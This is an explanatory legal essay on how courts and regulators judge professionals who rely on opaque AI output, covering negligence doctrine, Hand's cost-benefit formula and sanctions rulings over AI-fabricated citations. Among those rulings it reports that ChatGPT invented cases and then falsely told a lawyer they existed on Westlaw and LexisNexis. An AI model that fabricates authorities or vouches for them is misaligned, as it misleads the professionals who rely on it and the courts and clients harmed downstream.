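# How courts assign negligence when professionals rely on opaque AI recommendations

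## How the law judges a professional who relied on a machine

Lawyers, doctors, insurance reviewers and other professionals now act on the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as a list of precedents for a court brief, a reading of a brain scan, or a score for a patient's risk of getting worse. They usually cannot inspect how the system reached its result. When the result is wrong, a court or a licensing body may have to decide whether relying on it was careless, using rules that judges mostly developed long before the software existed. Those rules center on the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably careful member of the profession in the same circumstances. It is unsettled whether that standard requires someone who approves a machine's work to actually review it or, in practice, only to sign it.

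Few decisions have applied the standard to AI, so most of the guidance has to come from the general law. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a notice from a London barristers' chambers, says there have been few court cases in the area so far. In medicine, the review article *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 report by Sokol that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

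### The four elements of negligence

Someone suing for negligence has to establish four things: a duty of care on the defendant's part, a breach of that duty (conduct that falls short of the standard of care), a real injury or loss, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. English courts require the claimant to show both breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*).

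It is rarely disputed that a doctor owes a duty of care to a patient, or a lawyer to a client. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, considers who else might owe a duty when a healthcare provider uses an AI diagnostic system. The provider probably owes one to its patients, but it is much less clear whether the developer of the underlying model or the firm that prepared the training data does. That uncertainty gives an injured patient a reason to sue those most directly involved in their care, although the Commission adds that even they may escape liability if they used the system as intended and otherwise acted reasonably. In California, a statute called AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomy as a standalone defence, as Yao explains in *Acting with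 AI* (2026).

A negligence claim can fail on causation even when the defendant admits the breach. The leading English example is *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). *Case analysis* (Jones, 2002) sets out the facts. A two-year-old boy in hospital with croup had two episodes of breathing trouble. Staff called for a doctor both times, but no doctor came. About half an hour after the second episode, his airway blocked and his heart stopped, leaving him with severe brain damage; he later died. The health authority admitted the breach, and both sides agreed that inserting a breathing tube earlier would have prevented the cardiac arrest. But the defence argued that a doctor who had come would not have inserted one. The judge accepted expert evidence that leaving it out would have been competent care, and the claim failed.

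The reasoning about the doctor who never came also applies to a doctor who signs an AI report without reading it. The breach may be obvious, but the doctor is liable only if a proper review would probably have prevented the harm. If a careful reader would have agreed with the machine, the claim fails on causation.

### Custom and reasonableness

Courts set a professional's standard of care either by custom, meaning what members of the profession ordinarily do, or by what a reasonable member would have done, regardless of custom.

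English medical law starts with a standard close to professional custom. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or manual restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The defendants were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they had done. The UK Supreme Court still applied this rule in 2023, calling it the "professional practice test", according to Gatehouse Chambers' *Invitation to treat?* (2023).

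*Bolitho* added a limit by allowing judges to reject the profession's opinion if it cannot withstand logical analysis. Judges rarely do so, and those in *Bolitho* did not, but Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999) as a case where the court did. The court examined a failure to use available diagnostic technology and found that even a small chance of serious harm made the failure to refer the patient logically indefensible.

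American doctors had a similar privilege. Peters (2024) recounts in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that doctors began the twentieth century under the ordinary negligence rule and gained the power to set their own standard as their social standing rose. Defenders of this power argued that lay jurors should not second-guess medical methods, and that doctors as a group would put patients ahead of profit. Peters finds this argument hard to reconcile with how doctors practise. Fifteen years after a major study showed that tight glucose control reduces the complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests.

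The classic statement of the other approach is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. With working radios, the tug masters would have received an evening forecast bad enough to send a prudent master into shelter. Other tows on the route had already taken shelter after a milder morning forecast. The radios on board belonged to the masters personally and did not work. Only one shipping line routinely equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner could say it had followed common practice. Judge Learned Hand nevertheless held the tugs liable, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

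American medical law has been moving gradually towards Hand's position. Peters counted roughly 40% of states using the language of reasonable care by 2000, and a majority now have model jury instructions along those lines. Practical Neurology's *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report* (2025) records that the American Law Institute approved a new restatement of medical malpractice on 21 May 2024. The institute is a private body of judges, academics and practitioners whose "restatements" influence state courts. The new restatement defines reasonable care as the level of care that comparable providers regard as competent in comparable circumstances. Under this definition, custom is evidence of the standard but no longer settles it.

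*Regarded as Competent* (Nikolic, 2026) examines the limits of this change in detail. A doctor who follows an approach that a respectable minority of the profession accepts remains protected. Courts don't have to follow the restatement, and New York's highest court has called customary practice the "touchstone" of malpractice analysis. The same shift has not happened for lawyers. Peters quotes the Institute's earlier restatement on lawyers, which measures ordinary care by normal professional practice and says this is generally true of all professions.

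This difference could decide cases involving AI. Suppose that most radiologists in a region come to approve AI-drafted reports after a glance. Where custom sets the standard of care, a glance meets it, and an English judge could reject the practice only by finding that it has no logical basis. Under the Institute's wording, a patient could also argue that radiologists regard glancing as poor work even though they do it. Nikolic points out that this argument helps when doctors know their practice is deficient, but much less once their judgement has slipped along with their habits. After ten years of approving AI reports at a glance, radiologists may well think a glance is enough.

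In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on liability for AI harms. It is not legally binding, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Under the statement, as summarised in Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a court will need expert evidence on what a reasonable professional doing that specific task should have done, and will take existing regulatory guidelines into account. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports that the Taskforce's examples of careless use include failing to check output for errors and biases, and that the Taskforce also thinks a professional could be liable for not using AI.

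### Three routes to a penalty

A professional who relies carelessly on AI can face consequences other than a negligence claim. A judge can impose a sanction, which is a penalty for misconduct in a case. A licensing body can bring disciplinary proceedings, which threaten the professional's right to practise.

| | Civil negligence | Court sanction | Professional discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who complains | The injured client or patient | The opposing party, or the judge unprompted | A client, patient, colleague or judge, or the licensing body itself |
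| What the complainant or tribunal must establish | Duty, breach, causation and harm | Breach of a duty to the court, such as reasonable inquiry before signing a filing | Breach of the profession's rules on conduct or competence |
| Does anyone have to suffer harm? | Yes | No | No |
| What follows | Compensation | A fine, the other side's legal fees or another penalty | A reprimand, conditions on practice, suspension or loss of the licence |

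One act can lead to several of these routes. A lawyer who cites a case that an AI system invented may face a fine from the judge, a complaint to the bar and a lawsuit from the client. A judge reads every brief, and an opponent checks it for mistakes. Doctors' work gets no equivalent check, so their errors surface when a patient is hurt or somebody reports them. This difference helps explain why so many of the early decisions involve lawyers. Doctors can face disciplinary proceedings too. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sokol's report also mentions referrals to the General Medical Council, the UK regulator of doctors, over misuse of AI.

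A negligence claim requires harm, so if a doctor approves a hundred AI reports without reading them and all are correct, no patient can sue. A regulator could still act against the doctor. A judge could likewise penalise a lawyer for citing invented cases that misled nobody, because under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, signing a filing certifies that the signer first made a reasonable inquiry.

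### Three things called opacity

Professionals accused of negligence for relying on AI often argue that the system was a black box. That term covers at least three problems, which deserve different treatment.

The most familiar kind of opacity is that nobody can trace why the system produced a particular output. The Law Commission attributes this to developers keeping technical details secret and to mathematics too large and complex for experts to explain even with full access. In *State v Loomis*, for example, a Wisconsin judge sentenced a man partly on the basis of COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending using a method that was a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, in part because the score was not the only factor. The Commission also warns that a chatbot's explanation of its own answer comes from the same statistical process as the answer and may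 be no more reliable.

A separate difficulty arises when there is no independent source against which anyone could check the system's output. The system's error rate may also be unmeasured, either overall or for patients like the one being treated.

A case citation from a chatbot has a hidden derivation, but neither of the other two problems matters. Anyone can look the case up and find out whether it exists, whatever the chatbot's general record. A lawyer who protests that nobody could know how the chatbot came up with the case is correct, but the point is irrelevant. An AI reading of a scan is harder to check than a citation but easier to check than a risk score, because a radiologist can look at the same image, though she may miss what the software missed. A risk score can have all three problems at once. If a program puts a patient's chance of a heart attack this year at 3%, no register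 holds the true figure. Even the outcome proves little, since about three in every hundred patients with an accurate score of 3% will have a heart attack.

The fact that an AI's reasoning is hidden should therefore excuse very little on its own. CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that the Taskforce's draft statement listed "opacity of reasoning" among the features that its definition of AI was meant to capture. If opacity excused reliance, it would excuse nearly all reliance on AI.

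Berz proposes requirements for two stages. Before a hospital adopts a tool, doctors should have meaningful information about it and the institution should have endorsed it ("pre-deployment transparency"). Once the tool is in use, each output should come with enough explanation for a doctor to interpret it ("post-deployment interpretability"). An error rate belongs in the information provided before adoption, and a single doctor can hardly produce one on her own. The explanations partly show how the tool reached its output, but neither they nor the earlier information gives the doctor an independent source for checking a score. Berz also argues that courts may draw inferences against a party that controlled the relevant records and failed to keep or disclose them, so that defendants do not benefit from opacity.

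### When a check is worth its cost

How much checking does reasonable care require? Hand offered a way to think about it in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge full of flour, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. The attendant who should have been aboard had left 21 hours earlier. Had he been there, he would have found the leak and called nearby tugs, which had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. To decide whether his absence was a fault, Hand named three quantities: the probability of the accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). A person who skips the precaution is negligent if

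B < P × L.

In an example with invented numbers, a brief contains 20 citations that a chatbot supplied. Looking up each one takes 3 minutes, so checking them all takes an hour of the lawyer's time, which costs $400. Without the check, there is a 10% chance of a $10,000 loss in penalties, fees and wasted work. The expected loss, P × L, is 0.10 × $10,000, or $1,000. That is more than the $400 cost of the check, so the lawyer ought to do it. This changes only if the probability of the loss falls below 4%, where the expected loss is less than $400. If a paralegal does the lookups at $100 an hour, the threshold falls to 1%.

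The calculation assumes that the check catches every error. A fuller version, which Hand did not write down, would be B < e × P × L, where e is the share of errors that the check would catch. For invented cases e is close to 1, because they are missing from every legal database. It would be lower for real cases that the chatbot has misdescribed, because three minutes is enough to confirm that a case exists but usually not enough to read it.

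Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and the formula is more useful for explaining why a check is or is not worth doing than for predicting a verdict. Hand was tentative about the algebra, and he limited his ruling to requiring an attendant aboard during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour. English judges weigh much the same considerations, but Berz calls this a framework for judgement and "not a formula". In American medical cases, a plaintiff generally cannot win on this calculation alone. Nikolic discusses an illustration in the 2024 restatement in which a patient makes a common-sense argument about costs and benefits but loses after calling no expert.

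The arithmetic can't be done for the heart-attack score, because the doctor can't look up the right answer. She can take the history again or order another test, but that gives her a second estimate that may also be wrong, so nobody can assign a value to e. P is also unknown unless somebody has tested the program on similar patients.

Whether a doctor should re-examine a patient depends heavily on how often the score is wrong and how often re-examination catches the error. Suppose a ten-minute re-examination costs $50 and a missed heart attack costs $500,000. If the score is dangerously wrong for 1% of patients and re-examination catches half of those errors, the expected saving is 0.5 × 0.01 × $500,000, or $2,500, and the doctor plainly owes the patient the re-examination. If the score is wrong for 0.1% and re-examination catches one error in a hundred, the saving is $5, and she does not.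 Nobody in the consulting room can tell which estimates are closer to the truth. A court two years later may not be able to either, and will have to rely on expert testimony about what careful doctors do with such scores. For a new tool, doctors may not yet have a settled practice.

### Review and sign-off

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time and authority to find an error and change the result. Ritual sign-off is approval that is recorded as review but could not have found an error. It has an e of zero in the formula, so it adds no safety, however little it costs.

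Hand's barge cases contain an example of each, or something close to it. *The T.J. Hooper* also concerned the barges themselves, which sank when their pumps failed. The barge owner claimed to have used due diligence, but the court found the examinations of the pumps "perfunctory" and concluded that adequate ones would have prevented the loss. In *Carroll Towing*, a deckhand and a harbourmaster went aboard to make sure that a row of barges was safely moored. They adjusted the lines until they were satisfied, and the barges broke loose shortly afterwards. They were able to see the problem and had the authority to fix it, but they did the job badly. Negligence law readily covers a real review done carelessly, as this one was.

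A perfunctory approval is harder to spot when its paperwork looks the same as that of a careful review. A reviewer who has all the information she needs may also defer to the software because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it.

Three questions help show what a decision about AI requires: what the tribunal said the professional should have checked, whether someone in that position could have checked it, and whether a signature alone would have satisfied the tribunal. In the case of the barge pumps, the owner should have examined the pumps properly and could have done so, and the court did not accept a perfunctory inspection. Decisions about AI may be less clear. A tribunal may demand a check that nobody could have carried out, which in effect makes the professional liable for the machine's errors regardless of the care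 taken. Or it may fault a missing signature without asking whether the person signing would have checked anything.

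## Lawyers who filed invented cases: Mata v. Avianca and the appeals courts of 2026

Anyone can look up a citation, so lawyers who filed invented cases could hardly argue that checking was impossible. They mostly argued about what they had known, and judges had to decide how much that mattered. The first such dispute to attract wide attention in the US federal courts was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Judge Castel (2023) in New York penalised two lawyers and their firm.

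### ChatGPT as the only research

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT. He had never used it before and thought it was "like a super search engine".

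Schwartz's first prompt told the program to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit. The answer supported this argument but cited no cases. He then asked for case law, for "specific holdings" and for "more cases", and the program generated descriptions of decisions that did not exist. Schwartz never had the full text of any of them. He cited and quoted the excerpts in a filing of 1 March, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed because Schwartz had no right to practise in that court. LoDuca had read the filing for style and grammar but had not opened any of the cases.

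Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and they listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded the filing to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but did not alert the court. In April Judge Castel, whose own search had also failed, ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got a week's extension by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then filed excerpts that Schwartz had put together. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim over a death and turned into a dispute about a seat on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and thought that reading the opening passages was enough to expose it as fake.

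Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real. He gave the court undated screenshots from his phone showing its answers that the cases existed and were available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the big commercial databases. His affidavit in May strongly suggested that he had asked before making one of the two filings, which would have meant that the answers had misled him. In June he declared that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions on 4 May, by which time he "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was fake. Castel counted the change of story as evidence of bad faith. Asking ChatGPT was worthless as a check at either time, because the same program had invented the cases.

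### No inquiry, or a poor one

Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry that supports a belief that their legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing it. An invented case is not existing law, so the breach was plain. But Castel could not penalise the lawyers for carelessness alone. When an opponent asks for Rule 11 sanctions, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, after which the court can impose sanctions if the filing was objectively unreasonable. Castel had raised the matter himself, without a request from Avianca, and in that situation the Second Circuit requires subjective bad faith, which depends on what the lawyer actually knew or intended. Under the doctrine of conscious avoidance, a court can treat a lawyer as knowing that a case is fake if the lawyer was aware of a high probability that it was and deliberately avoided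 confirming it.

Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. He had told the court that ChatGPT was a "supplement" to his research when it was practically all the research he did. LoDuca had made no inquiry, although he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law, and he had lied about the vacation. Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

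When a judge considers sanctions without a request from the opponent, the bad-faith test can protect a lawyer who made only a token check, even one unlikely to find an error. Castel reasoned that an inadequate inquiry may not suggest bad faith, while the absence of any inquiry supports finding it. A lawyer who skimmed two of the cases and stopped might therefore escape the sanction that LoDuca received for opening none.

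### Five appeals rulings in four months

In 2026 the federal appeals courts applied other rules to the same conduct, most of which don't require bad faith. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, a California state appeals court imposed a $10,000 sanction on a lawyer for briefs full of fabricated quotations and citations, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion*. The court wrote that no court filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified". Two federal appeals courts have since quoted that line.

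The Tenth Circuit decided the first of these appeals, *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, on 9 February 2026. Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer representing herself, had sued Frontier for race discrimination after it left her off an overbooked flight. Her appeal brief cited seven cases that ChatGPT had invented and attributed false quotations or propositions to two real ones. The court applied Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 38, which lets it award damages, including legal fees, and up to double costs against someone who brings a frivolous appeal. An appeal can be frivolous "as argued" if the brief relies on irrelevant or misrepresented law, even if a respectable argument was available.

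The Tenth Circuit asked whether Amarsingh's conduct, viewed objectively, showed intentional or reckless disregard of a lawyer's duties to the court, a standard that did not require it to find bad faith. It found her reckless because she had completely failed to confirm that the cases she cited existed and supported her points, and to quote them accurately. The decision is not binding precedent, though lawyers may cite it for its persuasive value. Four days later the Tenth Circuit (2026) only warned a lawyer in an immigration case who had relied on one apparently fabricated decision.

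In the Fifth Circuit's 18 February opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misrepresentations in a reply brief by Heather Hersh. Hersh was appealing a sanction against a colleague for failing to investigate a client's claims before suing. She attributed one of the fabricated quotations to the opponent's own brief. She also told the court that a 1983 decision had reversed a sanctions award, when the decision had affirmed the award.

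Elrod relied on Appellate Rule 46(c), which allows discipline for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar", and on the court's inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process. She did not specify what state of mind either requires. The court concluded that Hersh had not verified the brief before filing it, as she should have. It also found that she had misled the court about where the quotations came from, and gave this as a further reason for the sanction.

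The Sixth Circuit ruled twice. Judge John K. Bush (2026) wrote the first decision, *Whiting v. City of Athens*, issued on 13 March. It concerned two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, whose briefs in three appeals over a city fireworks show contained more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. The court ordered them to explain who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. They replied that the order was void because no judge had signed it, and that the judges were harassing them.

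Bush used two powers, only one of which depends on the lawyer's state of mind. Rule 38 covers even an inadvertently frivolous appeal, but it permits only fees and costs. To add a fine, the court used its inherent power, which requires bad faith. The court had to find that the case was at least partly without merit, that the lawyer knew or should have known this, and that the lawyer had an improper purpose. It inferred the improper purpose from the attempt to use invented law to win what real law would not give. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the judges never expressly found that AI had produced the citations. They did not need to, because lawyers must read and verify every citation, whatever its source.

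The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) followed three weeks later. Steven Howe, a lawyer for 40 years, was representing a criminal defendant at public expense. A member of his staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company behind Westlaw, to produce a first draft of a brief, which Howe then worked on for six hours. He filed it under the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", the judges' first sign that AI had been used. The judges could not find three of its quotations in any legal authority. The brief also misstated the holdings of two real cases, one of which had upheld the kind of sentence increase that Howe said it had reversed.

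The Sixth Circuit based its decision on the ordinary professional duties of competence and candour, and did not specify a required state of mind. Howe should have examined every citation himself and supervised the AI draft instead of leaving that to staff. His case also shows that time spent on a document is weak evidence that anyone checked it. He had plainly worked on the brief but admitted that he had not adequately verified what the software wrote.

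The Ninth Circuit gave the fullest account of the duty in *Lnu v. Blanche*, issued on 3 June 2026. At a California immigration firm, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments. Two lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, read the drafts but by their own account did "not normally vet citations". The opening brief, which Sethi signed, cited two nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to two real ones. The case was strong enough without this false material, and the court ruled for his clients.

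The Ninth Circuit applied California's rules on competence and diligence, together with the federal rule that a brief must support its arguments with authorities. It placed the breach "at the point of signing and filing". For that breach, it doesn't matter whether a person or a program made the error, or whether the signer knew about AI's flaws. Lying about the error afterwards is a separate breach that requires knowledge, which the court inferred from the circumstances. Sethi's review was almost exactly a ritual sign-off, since nobody can discover that a case is invented by reading only the brief that cites it. The court told him that he should have read the authorities before signing.

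### Existence, support and quotation

Every case a lawyer cites must exist and support the point the lawyer cites it for, and any quotation from it must be accurate. These three requirements take very different amounts of work to check.

A lawyer can quickly check whether a case exists by looking up the full citation. Searching only for the name can falsely reassure the lawyer, because a real case may share it. One of ChatGPT's citations for Mata was to a 2008 appeals decision called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. No such decision exists, but the Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, on a different question. The "Jones v. Hamilton County" that the lawyers cited in *Whiting* also shared its name with a real case, which contradicted one of the points they had cited "Jones" to support.

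Quotations are nearly as easy to check. Searching the text of each opinion for the quoted words would have caught Howe's three and almost all of Hersh's 16, but it would not show whose words they were. According to the Ninth Circuit, one common error of legal AI tools is presenting an argument that the court rejected as though it were the court's ruling. A text search would miss this error because the quoted words do appear in the opinion.

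Lawyers can confirm that a case supports a proposition only by reading it. Sometimes a minute's reading exposes the error, as when Sethi cited *Singh v. Gonzales* on how to judge an asylum seeker's credibility. The case is about a late request to reopen proceedings. Other errors are subtler, and the Ninth Circuit conceded that some are hard to tell from poor legal reasoning. It called checking that a case is real and discusses the issue the "bare minimum", and said a competent lawyer must also "read and reason". The judges thought these subtler errors might prove more dangerous in the long run than invented cases, because lawyers and courts are more likely to miss them. They cited a study by Magesh and colleagues in which research tools from Westlaw and Lexis gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of test queries in 2024. The court accepted that the rates may have fallen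 since.

This duty can require more than Hand's formula would. In the earlier example, an hour of lookups cost $400 and prevented an expected loss of $1,000. If reading each of the 20 cases takes half an hour, the cost rises to $4,000, four times the expected loss. The Ninth Circuit requires lawyers to do that reading even though it would not be required under the formula. These figures overstate the difference, because the $10,000 loss in the example left out judges' time and the harm to other litigants, and because a lawyer needs to read the cases to argue from them.

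After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. Elrod recounts that thirteen people commented, many of them saying that existing rules already required accurate filings, and the court dropped the idea. The Ninth Circuit seems to have imposed a similar requirement on Sethi and Rounds. *Ninth Circuit draws the line on AI briefs*, a Reddit post by adversecounsel (2026), reports that for two years every lawyer at their firm must swear in each filing whether they used AI, and that the signer verified that all citations and quotations refer to existing authority. If the post has the terms right, the oath covers what a lawyer can confirm by looking up the citations, but not whether the cases support the argument.

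### Candour and the size of the bill

The penalties vary far more than the duty does, and much of the variation follows what the lawyers did after someone noticed.

| Ruling | The lawyers' response | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Castel, *Mata* | Stood by the cases for ten weeks | $5,000 jointly, and letters to the client and judges |
| Tenth Circuit, *Amarsingh* | Admitted using ChatGPT without checking, but partly blamed others | $1,000 towards Frontier's costs, and a disciplinary referral |
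| Elrod, *Fletcher* | Blamed public databases and admitted using AI only when asked directly | $2,500 |
| Bush, *Whiting* | Refused to answer and attacked the court | $15,000 each, the other side's reasonable fees for all three appeals, double costs, and a disciplinary referral |
| Sixth Circuit, *Farris* | Admitted the error promptly | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case, and a disciplinary referral |
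| Ninth Circuit, *Lnu* | Called the fakes typing errors and denied using AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

The sums for Sethi and Rounds come from the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. The two tried to cover up the AI use. Sethi asked to replace the invented "Eduardo v. Garland" with *Udo v. Garland*, a real case with a different citation that did not support the main point. At the hearing Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that someone might have. The Ninth Circuit said that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the two had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief. Elrod said much the same of Hersh.

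Candour does not explain everything in the table. Irion and Egli had previously been found dishonest towards courts, and their misconduct spanned three appeals. Howe was candid but still lost the case and his fee. The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week, and concluded that the courts agree on the duty to verify but disagree about how harshly to punish a breach.

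The size of a sanction also depends heavily on whether the lawyer must pay the opponent's fees. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, two lawyers owe $110,204.38 over briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained fabricated quotations. *Oregon AI Sanction*, an account of the two orders by the legal software company Vaquill, breaks the sum into a $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 of the defendants' legal fees, which make up 86% of the total. Gardiner Roberts' *Use of AI hallucinated cases results in 100K in penalties* calls the whole amount penalties, which makes the judge sound more punitive than he was. The fine alone is close to what Irion and Egli each paid. The sanction in *Mata* was smaller partly because Avianca never asked for its fees.

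According to *Parade of Horribles* (2026), from the Washington State Bar Association's NWSidebar, the Oregon judge set the fine with a formula based on fake citations and quotations, so it did not depend on how long the lawyers argued. The fee award covered the defendants' work on both the original motion and the sanctions dispute, so it could grow as long as the dispute continued. A lawyer who withdraws a bad brief the day someone questions it leaves the opponent with little to bill for. The judge also struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, because the evidence suggested that one of the clients had taken part. The case was not over as of October 2026.

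### Could the lawyer have known?

Schwartz testified that he had believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". Castel pointed to warnings that Schwartz himself had received, rather than saying that every lawyer should have known better in March 2023. Those warnings were the failed search for *Varghese*, Avianca's brief and the court's orders to produce the cases. A lawyer without them might have avoided a finding of bad faith, but would still have struggled to show a reasonable inquiry after citing decisions whose full text he had never seen.

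The excuse has since become less effective. The Tenth Circuit reduced Amarsingh's penalty partly because lawyers' use of AI was new when she filed her brief in January 2025. That was generous, because *Mata* had been decided 19 months before she filed. Elrod made no such allowance for Hersh, who filed her brief around September 2025. Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". She cited years of news stories and professional training, and a public database that by then listed 239 cases of AI fabrications by US lawyers.

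Howe had a better version of the defence because he had used a product from an established legal publisher, which a lawyer might reasonably expect to be safer than a general chatbot. It was safer in one respect, because the authorities it cited were real. The Sixth Circuit answered that the risks of relying on AI reflexively are well documented, and that lawyers should learn how a tool can go wrong before they use it, even one from a trusted provider.

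All of these replies treat fabrication as a danger that a careful lawyer would now foresee. The Ninth Circuit did not need to rely on foreseeability. Sethi said his firm banned AI and he had not known his writers were using it, but the court held that this did not change the duty he breached by filing. He had to read the cases he cited, just as he would have if a junior had typed the citations from memory.

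That answer is sturdier because it does not depend on how often the software is wrong. If a future tool invented one citation in a hundred thousand, a lawyer could argue that a fabrication was no longer foreseeable and that checking for one wasted the client's money. That argument would fail in the Ninth Circuit. Foreseeability would still matter when a court must find recklessness or bad faith, and when it sets the penalty. It may also matter more in medicine, where a doctor cannot look up whether a risk score is correct.

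## One brief, several lawyers: who has to do the checking

Teams usually handle large lawsuits, and a brief may carry the names of lawyers who never opened it. If everyone who signs must check the cited cases, several people share that duty, and each can say that a colleague was supposed to do it. Judge Julie Robinson dealt with five such signers in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas.

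### Five signers in Kansas

Lexos accused Overstock, an online retailer, of infringing its patents on changing the look of a website's cursor. Lexos's technical expert had worked from an incomplete definition of a key term, so Overstock asked the court to exclude his evidence. Sandeep Seth, a Texas lawyer with more than thirty years in practice, drafted the response. He asked ChatGPT for supporting cases twice, the second time telling it to act as a judge and write an order in his favour, and he didn't check any of the results.

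Robinson listed eleven defects. Several of the quotations did not exist. One real decision that Seth cited had upheld the exclusion of expert evidence based on a wrong definition, the opposite of what he claimed. Another case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, was invented, and its docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson herself had handled.

Seth had not told his colleagues about ChatGPT. Four of them put their names to his brief and to a second one that repeated some of the false quotations. All five told Robinson they had not meant to deceive her. That would have mattered under the bad-faith test Castel applied in *Mata*, but Robinson followed the Tenth Circuit, which asks only whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document. She also called the duty of inquiry nondelegable, meaning that signers remain responsible for it even if they leave the work to someone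 else. Nobody had checked the citations, so all five had broken the rule.

She then set the penalties according to each lawyer's fault.

| Lawyer | Part in the two briefs | Response to the judge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth | Wrote the faulty passages | Apologised and asked her to spare the others | $5,000, loss of admission to that court, a report to his licensing bodies, and a certificate of his firm's checking procedures |
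| Christopher Joe | Lead lawyer and head of a Texas firm; read neither brief | Accepted no responsibility | $3,000 and a certificate of his firm's checking procedures |
| Kenneth Kula | Senior lawyer at Joe's firm; read neither brief | Accepted no responsibility | $3,000 |
| David Cooper | Local counsel in Kansas; read both briefs but checked no citations | Accepted responsibility and apologised | $1,000 |
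| Michael Doell | Junior lawyer at Joe's firm; drafted other passages and made small edits | Said nobody expected him to review Seth's law | Public admonishment only |

Seth's mother and aunt were dying when he wrote the brief. Robinson sympathised, but pointed out that he could have asked for more time or for help from his co-counsel. She faulted him for using a tool he did not understand. He had also told her that about 95% of the brief was human work, when ChatGPT had supplied every citation except the generic ones on expert evidence. His promise never to use AI for case law again did not satisfy her, because a ban does not make anyone check. After the ruling, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026), Seth said that firms need "strict independent verification policies", which is much closer to what she had asked of him.

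Joe and Kula argued that their firm prohibited AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth of using it. But the prohibition did not bind outside co-counsel such as Seth, and Joe had not explained how the firm enforced it. Robinson thought Joe and Kula could easily have avoided the risk by not signing.

Cooper's position was more sympathetic. Federal courts often let out-of-state lawyers appear in a single case if a local lawyer joins them, and in Kansas that local lawyer must sign and file the papers. Cooper received the drafts on the day they were due and read them in full. No citation stood out to him, so he did not look any up, although he had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft from the same team. Robinson gave heavy weight to the fact that Cooper accepted he had a duty to check. Cooper had also barred himself for a year from acting as local counsel for outside lawyers.

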